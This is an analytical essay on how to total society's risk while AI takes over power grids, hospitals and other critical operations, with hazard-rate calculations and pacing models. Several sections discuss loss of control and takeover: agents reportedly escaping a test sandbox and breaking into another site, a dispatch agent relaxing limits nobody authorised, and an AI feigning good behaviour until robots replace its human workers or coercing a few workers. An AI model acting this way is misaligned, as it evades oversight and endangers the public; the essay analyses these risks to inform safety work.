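# The total risk to society while AI takes over critical operations

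## What the transition is and how its risk is counted

Power grids, water works, hospitals, transport, communications and essential manufacturing are critical operations because a failure in any of them soon endangers many people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is gradually taking on some of the work of running them. This change could both cause deaths and prevent them, and some researchers think it could end in a disaster from which society would not recover. Estimating the total risk requires deciding which dangers to count, over what period, and against what alternative. A regional power grid is a good first example because engineers have already worked out in some detail how its handover to AI might go.

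### Four stages of a handover

In a grid control room, licensed dispatchers keep supply equal to demand and every line below its limit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an overloaded line can set off a cascade of failures that ends in a large blackout.

In the first stage, AI advises. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations in real time. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to enter a transmission control room, offers several plans for relieving congestion over the next 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. A person chooses a plan and carries it out. According to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, utilities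 also use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but outputs that nobody can audit limit wider use.

At the second stage, AI acts with approval. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes a design for giving dispatch to AI agents, programs that accept a goal, break it into steps and carry them out. In its approval mode, the agent reworks the generation schedule during the day while people check it at set points, with minutes or hours to think. The pressure to go beyond advice comes from time limits, because a dispatcher who has to digest every result within a fifteen-minute cycle becomes the bottleneck. But sometimes no schedule satisfies all the limits, and somebody has to decide which one to relax. If the agent does so itself, it exercises an authority that nobody gave it, and later checks may miss this because they test the schedule against the altered limits.

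At the third stage, AI acts under supervision. The agent adjusts voltage or battery storage over seconds to minutes, without human approval for each action. It works within limits that people have set and calls for help when it goes outside them.

At the fourth stage people can no longer take over in time. An operator can reach this stage without choosing to. Zhang and colleagues argue that long, uneventful operation lets dispatchers' skills decay, and that this loss would not show up in the agent's performance data. They want operators to hold drills in which they withdraw the agent and test whether the staff on duty can do its work at the original pace. Operators can also reach this stage if the grid becomes too fast for people. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI systems creating a grid that operates by the second, much faster than people can respond.

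Protective equipment already cuts off faulty lines within milliseconds, too fast for a dispatcher to do the same job. Engineers can test that equipment before they install it, and it will behave the same way afterwards. An AI agent's behavior depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it has, so earlier test results may no longer apply. It is therefore important to have a fallback, meaning that people or simpler machines can keep the operation going when the AI fails or someone switches it off. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require a fallback even in their mode of full AI control.

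The later stages are mostly plans so far. Zhang and colleagues present their failure modes as predictions because the few existing prototypes run on simulators. Work toward these stages is still being funded. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy's 278 research awards of July 2026 include one for an agent-based engine for local distribution networks.

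### The period and the total

The transition period runs from the first AI systems able to do serious harm or good at scale until AI runs most critical operations under tested safeguards. It has no agreed start or end, because people can disagree about whether present systems already qualify and about what counts as "most" and "tested". Society also adopts AI unevenly. A single power grid might use AI advice for maintenance, supervised AI for batteries and no AI for restarting after a blackout, while the hospital it supplies might be at a different stage.

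Some writers describe a transition with a definite end, which a gradual handover of grids and hospitals lacks. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the danger from AI jumps when somebody creates a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people in practically every field. The danger then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or an AI with suitable goals can prevent later ones.

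Any figure for the whole period therefore needs to include the dates it covers. A three percent risk over five years is a much higher average risk per year than three percent over fifty. *Handling Time-Cumulated Risk Measures Through Frequencies and Probabilities*, a section of a book on risk modelling, makes the general point that a risk measure should specify its time basis.

Aggregate risk is the added danger to society, summed over the whole transition period and across all sectors and causes, minus the harm that AI prevents.

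### Adding danger up over time

The tool for the first sum is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write it as λ. To find the chance of getting through a long period, cut the period into short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λΔt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the period:

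H = ∫ λ(t) dt

H is the cumulative hazard. The probability that the event happens at some time in the period is whatever remains:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In a hypothetical example, the event is a week-long blackout of a whole region. The hazard rate is 0.001 a month while AI only advises, rises to 0.004 in the year when agents begin to act, and settles at 0.002 once operators have found the worst faults.

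| Period | Hazard rate per month | Added to H | H so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–12 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| Months 13–24 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 5.8% |
| Months 25–36 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 8.1% |

The risk of the blackout never exceeds about one in 250 in any month, but over three years the chance of it is about one in twelve. More than half of H comes from the middle year. A low rate can also produce a large total risk if it lasts long enough. A rate of 0.001 a month gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent after ten years, and the probability reaches 30 percent after thirty years. A regulator who looked only at the coming month would see a risk of one in a thousand each time.

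While H is small, it and the probability are nearly equal. The gap widens as H grows, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and H has no upper limit. An H of 1 corresponds to a probability of 63 percent, and an H of 2 to 86 percent. It is therefore safer to add hazards first and convert the total to a probability at the end. Hazard rates for separate causes of the same event can also be added, provided the analyst counts a fault shared by several sectors only once.

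None of this gives the value of λ, and estimating it is the hard part. If every rate in the table were ten times higher, the total risk would rise from 8 percent to 57 percent; if ten times lower, it would fall below 1 percent. A tenfold error would be easy to make, because there is no series of past society-wide AI disasters from which to estimate the rate.

### State hazard and step hazard

In the table, danger builds up month by month, but some dangers do not work that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), credits him as the apparent originator.

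A state hazard adds risk for as long as one stays in a given condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring risks a fire every night, so two years there are about twice as dangerous as one. A step hazard comes from moving to a new condition. When an electrician replaces the wiring and turns the power back on, a mistake in the work may start a fire, and that chance depends little on how long the job took. Bostrom uses the word "step"; Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calls the same thing a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020).

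The family can end the state risk only by accepting the step risk. Much of the argument about waiting involves the same tradeoff. According to the EA Forum entry, a state risk gives some reason to leave the state soon, whereas a step risk creates no presumption for or against postponement. How speed changes each risk depends on details that these two labels leave out.

Monthly rates and one-time steps both add to the cumulative hazard, H. A step with probability p of causing the event adds −ln(1 − p). In the blackout example, if the switch to agents carried its own 2 percent chance of causing the blackout, on top of the monthly rates, it would add 0.020 to H and raise the three-year probability from 8.1 to about 9.9 percent.

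Some cases involve both a step and a state. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, but it created a state that has lasted for decades, in which the danger rises and falls with relations between governments. An AI handover could likewise involve a risky switch followed by a long dependence on the system. An estimate that covers only the switch would omit the risk from that dependence.

### Routine harm and catastrophe

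Aggregate risk is the harm done minus the harm prevented. This is simple to calculate for routine harms such as local outages, medication errors and traffic collisions, which happen often enough to count. If an AI system causes 40 deaths a year and prevents 100, there are 60 fewer deaths. The result can still be unjust in a way the total doesn't show, because the people who die may not be those who would have died otherwise. RAND gives the example of an AI that improves the grid's performance by diverting energy away from older, less efficient homes.

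Catastrophes need to be counted separately. A catastrophe here is a harm so large or irreversible that later benefits cannot make up for it, though authors set the threshold differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows Ord in reserving "existential" for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A blackout that killed a hundred thousand people would fall well short of that, though many would call it a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is measured as the probability that such an event happens at all, because even one would be too many.

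Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that technology's benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks, and longer lives and higher incomes support this. But he said there have been too few generations of technological progress to show what once-a-century events look like. He suggested that measuring a one percent probability by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten bad outcomes. Nobody can run that experiment on civilization, so the estimates have to come from indirect evidence and reasoning.

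People disagree about whether lives saved in routine operation can offset a chance of catastrophe. Those who think they can compare expected deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths, so an AI system that saves more than 10,000 people more than offsets it. There are two good reasons to doubt this. If the catastrophe is extinction, the loss includes everyone who would have lived later, and there is no agreed number for that. Also, routine deaths can be counted, but the estimate for catastrophe is a judgement that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large would outweigh the count. It is less contentious to offset one probability of catastrophe against another, as when AI makes its own disasters possible but helps to prevent an engineered pandemic.

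Grid engineers already keep something like these two accounts. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes them as planning for adverse conditions instead of typical days. RAND researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. They also warned that an AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster that was poorly represented in its training data. A better result for the cold week would not address that risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent should earn more autonomy through evidence from rare conditions, and that accumulated running hours should not count.

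### The background hazard

The background hazard is the deaths and disasters that would occur without the new system and that continue while society waits. For example, people died in blackouts before AI was used in control rooms, and they would continue to die in them without it. Both accounts should be compared with this hazard, because zero risk is impossible.

If the grid in the blackout example had a constant hazard rate of 0.0015 a month without AI, H over 36 months would be 0.054 and the probability of a blackout would be 5.3 percent. With the handover the probability is 8.1 percent, so the handover adds 2.8 percentage points, about a third of the 8.1 points it would appear to add if the grid without AI were assumed to carry no risk. In the first year the handover lowers the risk, because the hazard rate is then 0.001 a month instead of 0.0015.

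The background risk may change over time. Zhang and colleagues argue that variable wind and solar generation increases the work of dispatch faster than the number of licensed dispatchers can grow. If they are right, a grid run without AI will become less safe, and last year's blackout record would understate the background risk. Better training or conventional software could lower that risk.

The background risk is much harder to establish for catastrophes. McAleese, using Ord's estimates, puts the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at only about 0.003 percent a year, or 0.3 percent a century. Risks from other technologies that humanity may develop, mainly engineered pandemics, add roughly another 8 percent this century. Including them raises the background risk nearly thirtyfold, even without counting AI. These figures are Ord's judgements,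 not observed frequencies.

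## Which risks come before AI runs critical operations, and which come after

The dangers that AI adds to the background hazard begin at different times. An early risk can occur while people still run critical operations, because it requires only a capable AI system somewhere and a weak defence. A late risk can occur only once society depends on AI to run those operations. For example, criminals with a good AI system could break into the network of a hospital that has never used AI, so that risk is early. The same hospital cannot lose its ability to work without AI, because it works that way every day, so losing that ability is a late risk.

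A hospital that delays using AI also delays its late risks, but this doesn't stop the criminals, and the hospital may lack tools that would help keep them out. Early risks also continue after the handover, and an attack on the hospital's computers does more damage once nobody there can work from paper charts.

### Risks that need only capable AI and weak defences

Cyberattack is an early risk because the victim need not use AI. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI could help attackers find flaws in software, write malicious programs, and compose messages that trick staff into giving up access. Power grids and hospitals are among the likely targets. In 2017, before today's AI tools existed, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million. Operators that take months to install fixes for known software flaws are most at risk.

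The risk that AI helps people make biological weapons also comes before AI runs critical operations. Bales worries that a language model could advise a group that would otherwise lack the skill. If more groups could make these weapons, there would also be more places where a dangerous agent could leak by accident, and even highly secure laboratories have had leaks. In February 2025 he thought that the models of the time probably did not raise the risk substantially, but that later ones might.

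Some AI agents have attacked the systems of an organisation that had not put them in charge of anything. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* describes agents that escaped a sealed test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Operators can also make mistakes when they first use AI in critical operations, since nobody has yet seen how the system behaves there. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) expect AI to struggle with crises beyond its training and would limit its autonomy according to the task's complexity, the level of risk and how severe a failure would be.

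These errors may not end after the first year. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will occasionally have accidents however well people run them. On this view, every new system brings its own faults, so a country that often replaces its AI faces the same step hazard each time. Jackson argues that countries prepared for such accidents could gain more from AI than the countries that build the best systems first.

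### Risks that need dependence

Bales gives two conditions under which AI would make accidents worse than they are now. First, AI might make more errors than people but cost less, so that operators install it anyway. This can happen in the first deployments. Second, AI might make fewer errors than people but cause larger accidents when it fails, which can happen only once many services depend on it.

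A hypothetical region with ten power plants illustrates the second condition. Each plant's operators cause one shutdown every ten years, so on average one plant a year shuts down, and the other nine cover for it. A single AI system then takes over all ten plants. It fails only once every twenty years, but each failure stops every plant at once, leaving the region without power. This is called a common-cause failure. The average falls from one plant shutdown a year to half of one, so a record of average performance would show an improvement until the day the system failed.

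SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a warning from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that one attack on the AI sector could spread across several industries. The group also argues that the concentration of leading AI companies and computing power in the United States makes the country especially exposed. The warning is plausible, but the size of the risk depends on how many utilities, hospitals and railways rely on the same model for essential work such as running pumps, more than on how many companies use it for tasks such as drafting emails.

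Such a failure lasts longer when people can no longer take over from the AI. A blackout that might last hours if staff can still run the plants by hand might last weeks if they have retired or fallen out of practice. AI also needs electricity, which could make recovery even harder. If a grid needed AI to restart after a blackout, and that AI ran in a data centre on the same grid, the grid could not restart without a separate power supply or people who knew the procedure.

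Bales's main argument is that separate AI harms may interact and do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, if a cyberattack hit a utility that had lost its fallback, an analyst who estimated the harm from each problem separately and added the two would underestimate the total.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a late risk that needs no rebellious AI and no sudden failure. Their argument has six steps:

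1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work.
3. If AI does the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
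5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI, for example, can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the second and third steps. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms have a reason to produce what people want. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army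 and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

That comparison only partly supports the third step. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, which suggests that existing institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. Pensioners in rich countries also keep considerable political influence, although few of them work. A defender of the argument could reply that Norway and the pensioners are both in societies where most other adults still work, and that nobody has seen a society where almost none do. This reply is fair, but it also means that history can't settle the question.

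Another objection is that the systems will correct each other. For example, if automation makes people poor, the state can tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem to the state, because citizens who live on its payments depend on its goodwill, while it no longer depends on their taxes. They add that influence between the systems can also work against the public, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Redistribution could still work, but it would need legal protection that holds even when the people it protects have little economic power.

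Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and are perhaps richer than now but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Critical operations would suffer under absolute disempowerment, because markets might no longer fund infrastructure and supply chains that only people need.

Early signs could be misleading. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising pay would be weak evidence that all is well. The paper suggests tracking measures such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. None of the six steps comes with a rate that an analyst could put into the cumulative hazard.

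### When AI already holds the means

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It separates minor deviations from two more serious categories. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it at a cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

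Stix and colleagues argue that companies and governments will probably lose their initial caution because they gain by giving AI more access and authority. Eventually, they argue, an advanced system will have everything it needs to cause a loss of control, or will be able to get it without further human help. They call this a state of vulnerability and compare it to a bomb that lacks only a spark.

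A loss of control could start with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend. It could also start with a pure malfunction, with no wrong goal behind it. In one harmless example, users asked early language models about a string of letters that was very rare in the training data, and the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove that a serious malfunction would never occur. The paper therefore calls every deployment "a roll of the dice" and predicts that society would face a loss of control sooner or later.

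The weak point is the inference from "possible" to "sooner or later". Suppose the hazard rate in a state of vulnerability stays at 1 percent a year. After a hundred years, the cumulative hazard H is 1 and the probability of a malfunction is 63 percent, and it keeps rising toward certainty. Now suppose engineers learn from small failures and halve the rate every year. H then never exceeds 0.02, and the probability stays below 2 percent however long society waits. Both cases start with the same hazard rate, and in both a malfunction always remains possible, so the conclusion depends on how the rate changes, which Stix and colleagues do not estimate. They defend their assumption partly as a precaution, which is a good reason to prepare but does not make the event more likely.

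A malfunction is also a long way from a disaster, because it would have to do large-scale harm and continue despite attempts to stop it. A strange answer about a rare word does neither. But each change to a system's tools, permissions or surroundings does bring a new risk, which adds a step hazard to the yearly rate.

This risk comes mostly after AI takes over critical operations, because a state of vulnerability usually arises when people give AI control of something important. But Stix and colleagues also describe a system that gains access by exploiting security flaws, which could happen while people still run the power grid. Their main remedy, giving each system only the permissions its task requires, applies in both cases. For example, an AI that plans maintenance doesn't need permission to open circuit breakers.

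### The time for cheap corrections

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that operators should act early on the risks that come later. AI is becoming essential to power, transport and communications, and it also depends on them. As it replaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Safeguards that are affordable now may later become too expensive or impractical. Pendleton and colleagues think current investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost of these safeguards.

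Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also warned in January 2024 about dependence on a few cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since confirmed the danger.

The precedent shows that adding security afterwards is slow and expensive, but not that it ever becomes impossible, since utilities are still adding defences thirty years later. Acting early has a drawback too, because AI models change within months and a safeguard built around one may not suit the next. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that would be useful with any model, such as manual controls, trained staff and contracts that let an operator change supplier. A plant can keep its existing manual controls cheaply, but restoring them after ten years would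 require new equipment and people who remember how to run the plant by hand.

### Does AI's need for people protect them?

One reason to expect the worst disasters after AI takes over critical operations is that AI cannot yet keep running without people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in reply to the claim that a hostile AI could kill everyone at once. People run the power stations and make the replacement parts. The processors AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a global supply chain. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed these people would lose its chance of achieving any long-term goals.

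In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this protection will last. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without human labour within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra expects better robot "brains" to remove the main obstacle. Lee points to other obstacles, including hands, batteries, repairs and the many small jobs in scattered places. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need somebody present for the one percent of the work that a robot cannot do. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI.

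An AI that needs human workers might get around this protection by threatening, paying or persuading them. AI Impacts replies that it would have to win over people in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a small chosen group. That holds while the AI needs millions of workers, but Cotra points out that once thousands or hundreds are enough, a few coerced people or willing helpers could make a takeover possible. An AI's dependence on people also doesn't guarantee that it would treat them well. A participant in the online discussion *The AI Apocalypse Myth* notes that people depend on animals and that most of those animals are livestock.

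An AI could also behave well until robots had taken over the necessary work. AI Impacts argues that an AI would first have to test whether it could run a chip factory or a power grid by itself, and that people would notice. But companies may run those tests for it, openly and for profit. Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip production within a few years. The AI would then need no secret preparations, and a successful test would look like a commercial success. It might not have to wait until the whole economy was automated either, since existing processors and solar panels could keep a small AI population running for years while it built the rest.

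The argument also depends on the AI judging its own position correctly. It might overestimate its skill with machinery, act too soon and destroy both itself and its victims. Nor does the argument cover a pure malfunction, which involves no judgement.

Finally, many harms don't depend on the AI having a plan to survive. A person who uses AI to attack a water system does not care whether the AI survives. A blackout could kill thousands of people and still leave enough workers to run every chip factory. An AI without long-term goals has no reason to protect its future, though AI Impacts notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

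The argument therefore gives a fairly good reason to think that a far-sighted AI is unlikely to deliberately exterminate humans early in the transition. It gives little reason to think the other risks are lower, and it becomes weaker as automation spreads.

### Attackers first, defenders later

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will find and fix flaws before they release new software. In the short run, attackers could gain more if AI companies are careless about how they release the models. They add that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

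The long-run forecast is based on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, they helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its model, and the security expert Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. Outsiders can still check part of the claim, because the maintainers of several widely used programs have patched flaws the model found, but the forecast about who benefits in the long run cannot be checked yet.

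The forecast depends on repair keeping up with discovery. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. This figure comes from the first weeks, when people were still checking reports before sending them out, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws will remain in the end. But Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* also describes a period when defenders will know of far more weaknesses than they can fix.

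A patch can even increase the danger for operators who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a new patch into a working attack. A company that installed patches in 20 days was safe from such attacks, while a water utility that took 90 days was exposed for 60. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days and the utility for 89. Fuzzers are therefore a better precedent for software makers than for operators of old equipment.

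Anthropic's remedy is to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early access to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October the company expanded a separate program that lets qualifying security professionals apply for access to its advanced cyber capabilities. It also acknowledged that securing the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI could advance substantially in months. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicts that this will give defenders with ample resources a temporary advantage. Small utilities with nobody to run the tools or install the repairs will probably benefit later.

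By November 2026, the industry group OT Cyber Coalition was reporting in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers were already using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences could respond. The report draws on testimony from nearly 70 people in the field at four roundtables and does not measure how much damage AI has added. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that attackers will have an early advantage over slow operators. Defenders could plausibly gain an advantage later in new software, but this is much less certain for equipment that stays in service for decades.

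### Where wider use lowers the risk

Cyber defence is the clearest case where wider use of AI could make society safer. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* predicts that AI will give operators better tools to detect and respond to attacks, but also bring new cyber threats. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes expert meetings in cycles of four to six weeks to produce guidance for operators who want to use AI to examine their software. Operators can use AI this way without letting it run any of their operations.

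Wider use also lowers the risk of routine accidents wherever AI makes fewer mistakes than the people or machines it replaces, provided that its rare failures stay small. But wider use generally raises the risks that come after AI takes over, because those risks come from dependence on it. Operators can limit the increase by using different models for different services and by keeping their staff in practice. Using AI for defense involves the same tradeoff. If every utility relied on the same model for security, one flaw could expose them all.

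The peaks in the table are judgements based on what each risk requires, since no society has yet been through the whole transition.

| Risk | What it requires | When it probably peaks | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on operators who patch slowly | AI that can find and exploit flaws; unrepaired software | Early, while discovery is faster than repair; later for old equipment | Tests on simulated networks, attack records, repair times |
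| Help with biological weapons | A capable model without effective safeguards; materials and a laboratory | Early, but it could last as long as defences remain weak | Laboratory trials, expert judgement |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Agents with tools; weak containment | Early, as agents spread; possibly again as they gain authority | Incident reports, controlled tests |
| Errors in first deployments | A new system in live use; little experience with it | Soon after each handover or major change | Operating records, trials |
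| Lost fallback | Long reliance on AI; staff or equipment no longer ready | Late, once experienced staff have left | Measured skill loss, for example among doctors; drills without AI |
| One model behind many services | A shared model or supplier that operators cannot quickly replace | Late, when the most services share it | Engineering models, past cloud outages |
| People losing influence | AI doing most economic and government work | Last, after most work is automated | Argument, historical comparison, economic data |
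| AI that holds the means to disable infrastructure | Broad access and ability, plus misalignment or malfunction | Middle to late, as permissions grow | Tests of AI behaviour, incident reports, reviews of permissions |
| Deliberate extermination by AI | Hostile long-term goals; little remaining need for human workers | Late, once few workers are necessary | Argument, forecasts, data on automation |

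## Models of how danger accumulates at different speeds

Society could try to get through the dangerous part of the transition quickly, or take longer and use the time to prepare. Formal models show that either course can be safer, depending on how much of the danger builds up with time, how much comes from each advance, and how much protection people can develop while they wait.

### What speed changes

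Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates time from progress with an accounting identity. Let F be the capability of the most advanced AI, running from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Write h(F) for the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) for the step hazard per unit of capability gained. If t′(F) is the time developers spend per unit of capability, and nobody does any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

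H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Both integrals run from F = 0 to F = 1. Slower development increases t′(F) and therefore the first integral. The second integral has no time term, so speed does not affect it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a weaker AI system and later replaces it with a stronger one. The weaker system adds 0.001 to H a month, the stronger one adds 0.01 a month, and each release adds 0.05.

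| Development path | Months with weaker / stronger system | H from time | H from releases | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 / 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 18.9% |
| Half speed | 20 / 20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 27.4% |
| Long wait with the weaker system | 30 / 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 20.5% |
| Half speed, with research that halves every hazard | 20 / 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 14.8% |

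Going at half speed raises the risk by more than eight percentage points. If the developer spends all the extra months with the weaker system, the risk hardly changes, because that system is not very dangerous. In the last row, the developer uses the extra time for safety research, and the slower path becomes the safest of the four. The research has to remove about a third of the hazard for half speed to be as safe as full speed.

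Gan represents what researchers have learned as a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). An S of 0.69 halves the hazard, and an S of 1.39 quarters it. Knowledge gained from a weak model keeps protecting people when stronger models arrive, so one month of early research lowers the hazard in every later month. The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

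where dF/dt is the speed at which capability grows. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile when the extra research lowers later hazards by more than the extra months add.

### When faster progress is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who want humanity to survive should usually favour faster technological progress. It starts with a case where the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If later technology never brings the hazard rate down toward zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress. If it does bring the rate down far enough, society passes through a dangerous period, which lasts longer when progress is slower.

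Suppose the stretch takes 50 years at the present pace and carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.10, and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. At half the pace, the stretch takes 100 years and the probability is 18.1 percent. If progress stops partway, the hazard continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that the world returned to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

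They also give a reason to expect that the hazard will fall. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough. In their illustrative simulation, with a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small effect favours speed, but changes in several assumptions would reverse it.

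One such assumption is that protection speeds up along with everything else, but treaties, courts and public agencies may take the same number of years to build however fast technology moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), that falls on a fixed schedule as protection improves. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, H adds up to 2 over all time and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

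Danger might also come from developing technology. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time development takes, so total risk stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate, so total risk doubles. The hazard rate could rise this steeply if developers who hurry skip tests, or if several failures at once overwhelm the people who respond to them. When ζ is below 1, faster progress still lowers total risk.

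Good policy makes speed safer in this case too, if one measure can cover many experiments at once, as when a city tests wastewater for new diseases. Policy helps less when every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments balance consumption and safety optimally, and acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion.

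The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Most importantly for AI, this result is about speeding up all technology evenly. A regulator who slows the most capable AI systems while others continue to develop vaccines, repair software and study AI safety changes the order in which technologies arrive, and the result is not evidence against doing that. It is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it does not settle whether AI in particular is now advancing too fast.

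### Four ways to slow AI development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, proposes four rules the US government could impose on leading AI companies:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most advanced models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
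- **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI to help develop AI only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it at, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on risk would work best if the government ran it well, because each company could lower its risk in the cheapest way, whether by using a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the ceiling depends on assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for low estimates. The share of computing power a company devotes to safety work is easier to check. To stop companies from passing off ordinary development as safety work, the group would make them publish the results, so that competitors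 would also benefit.

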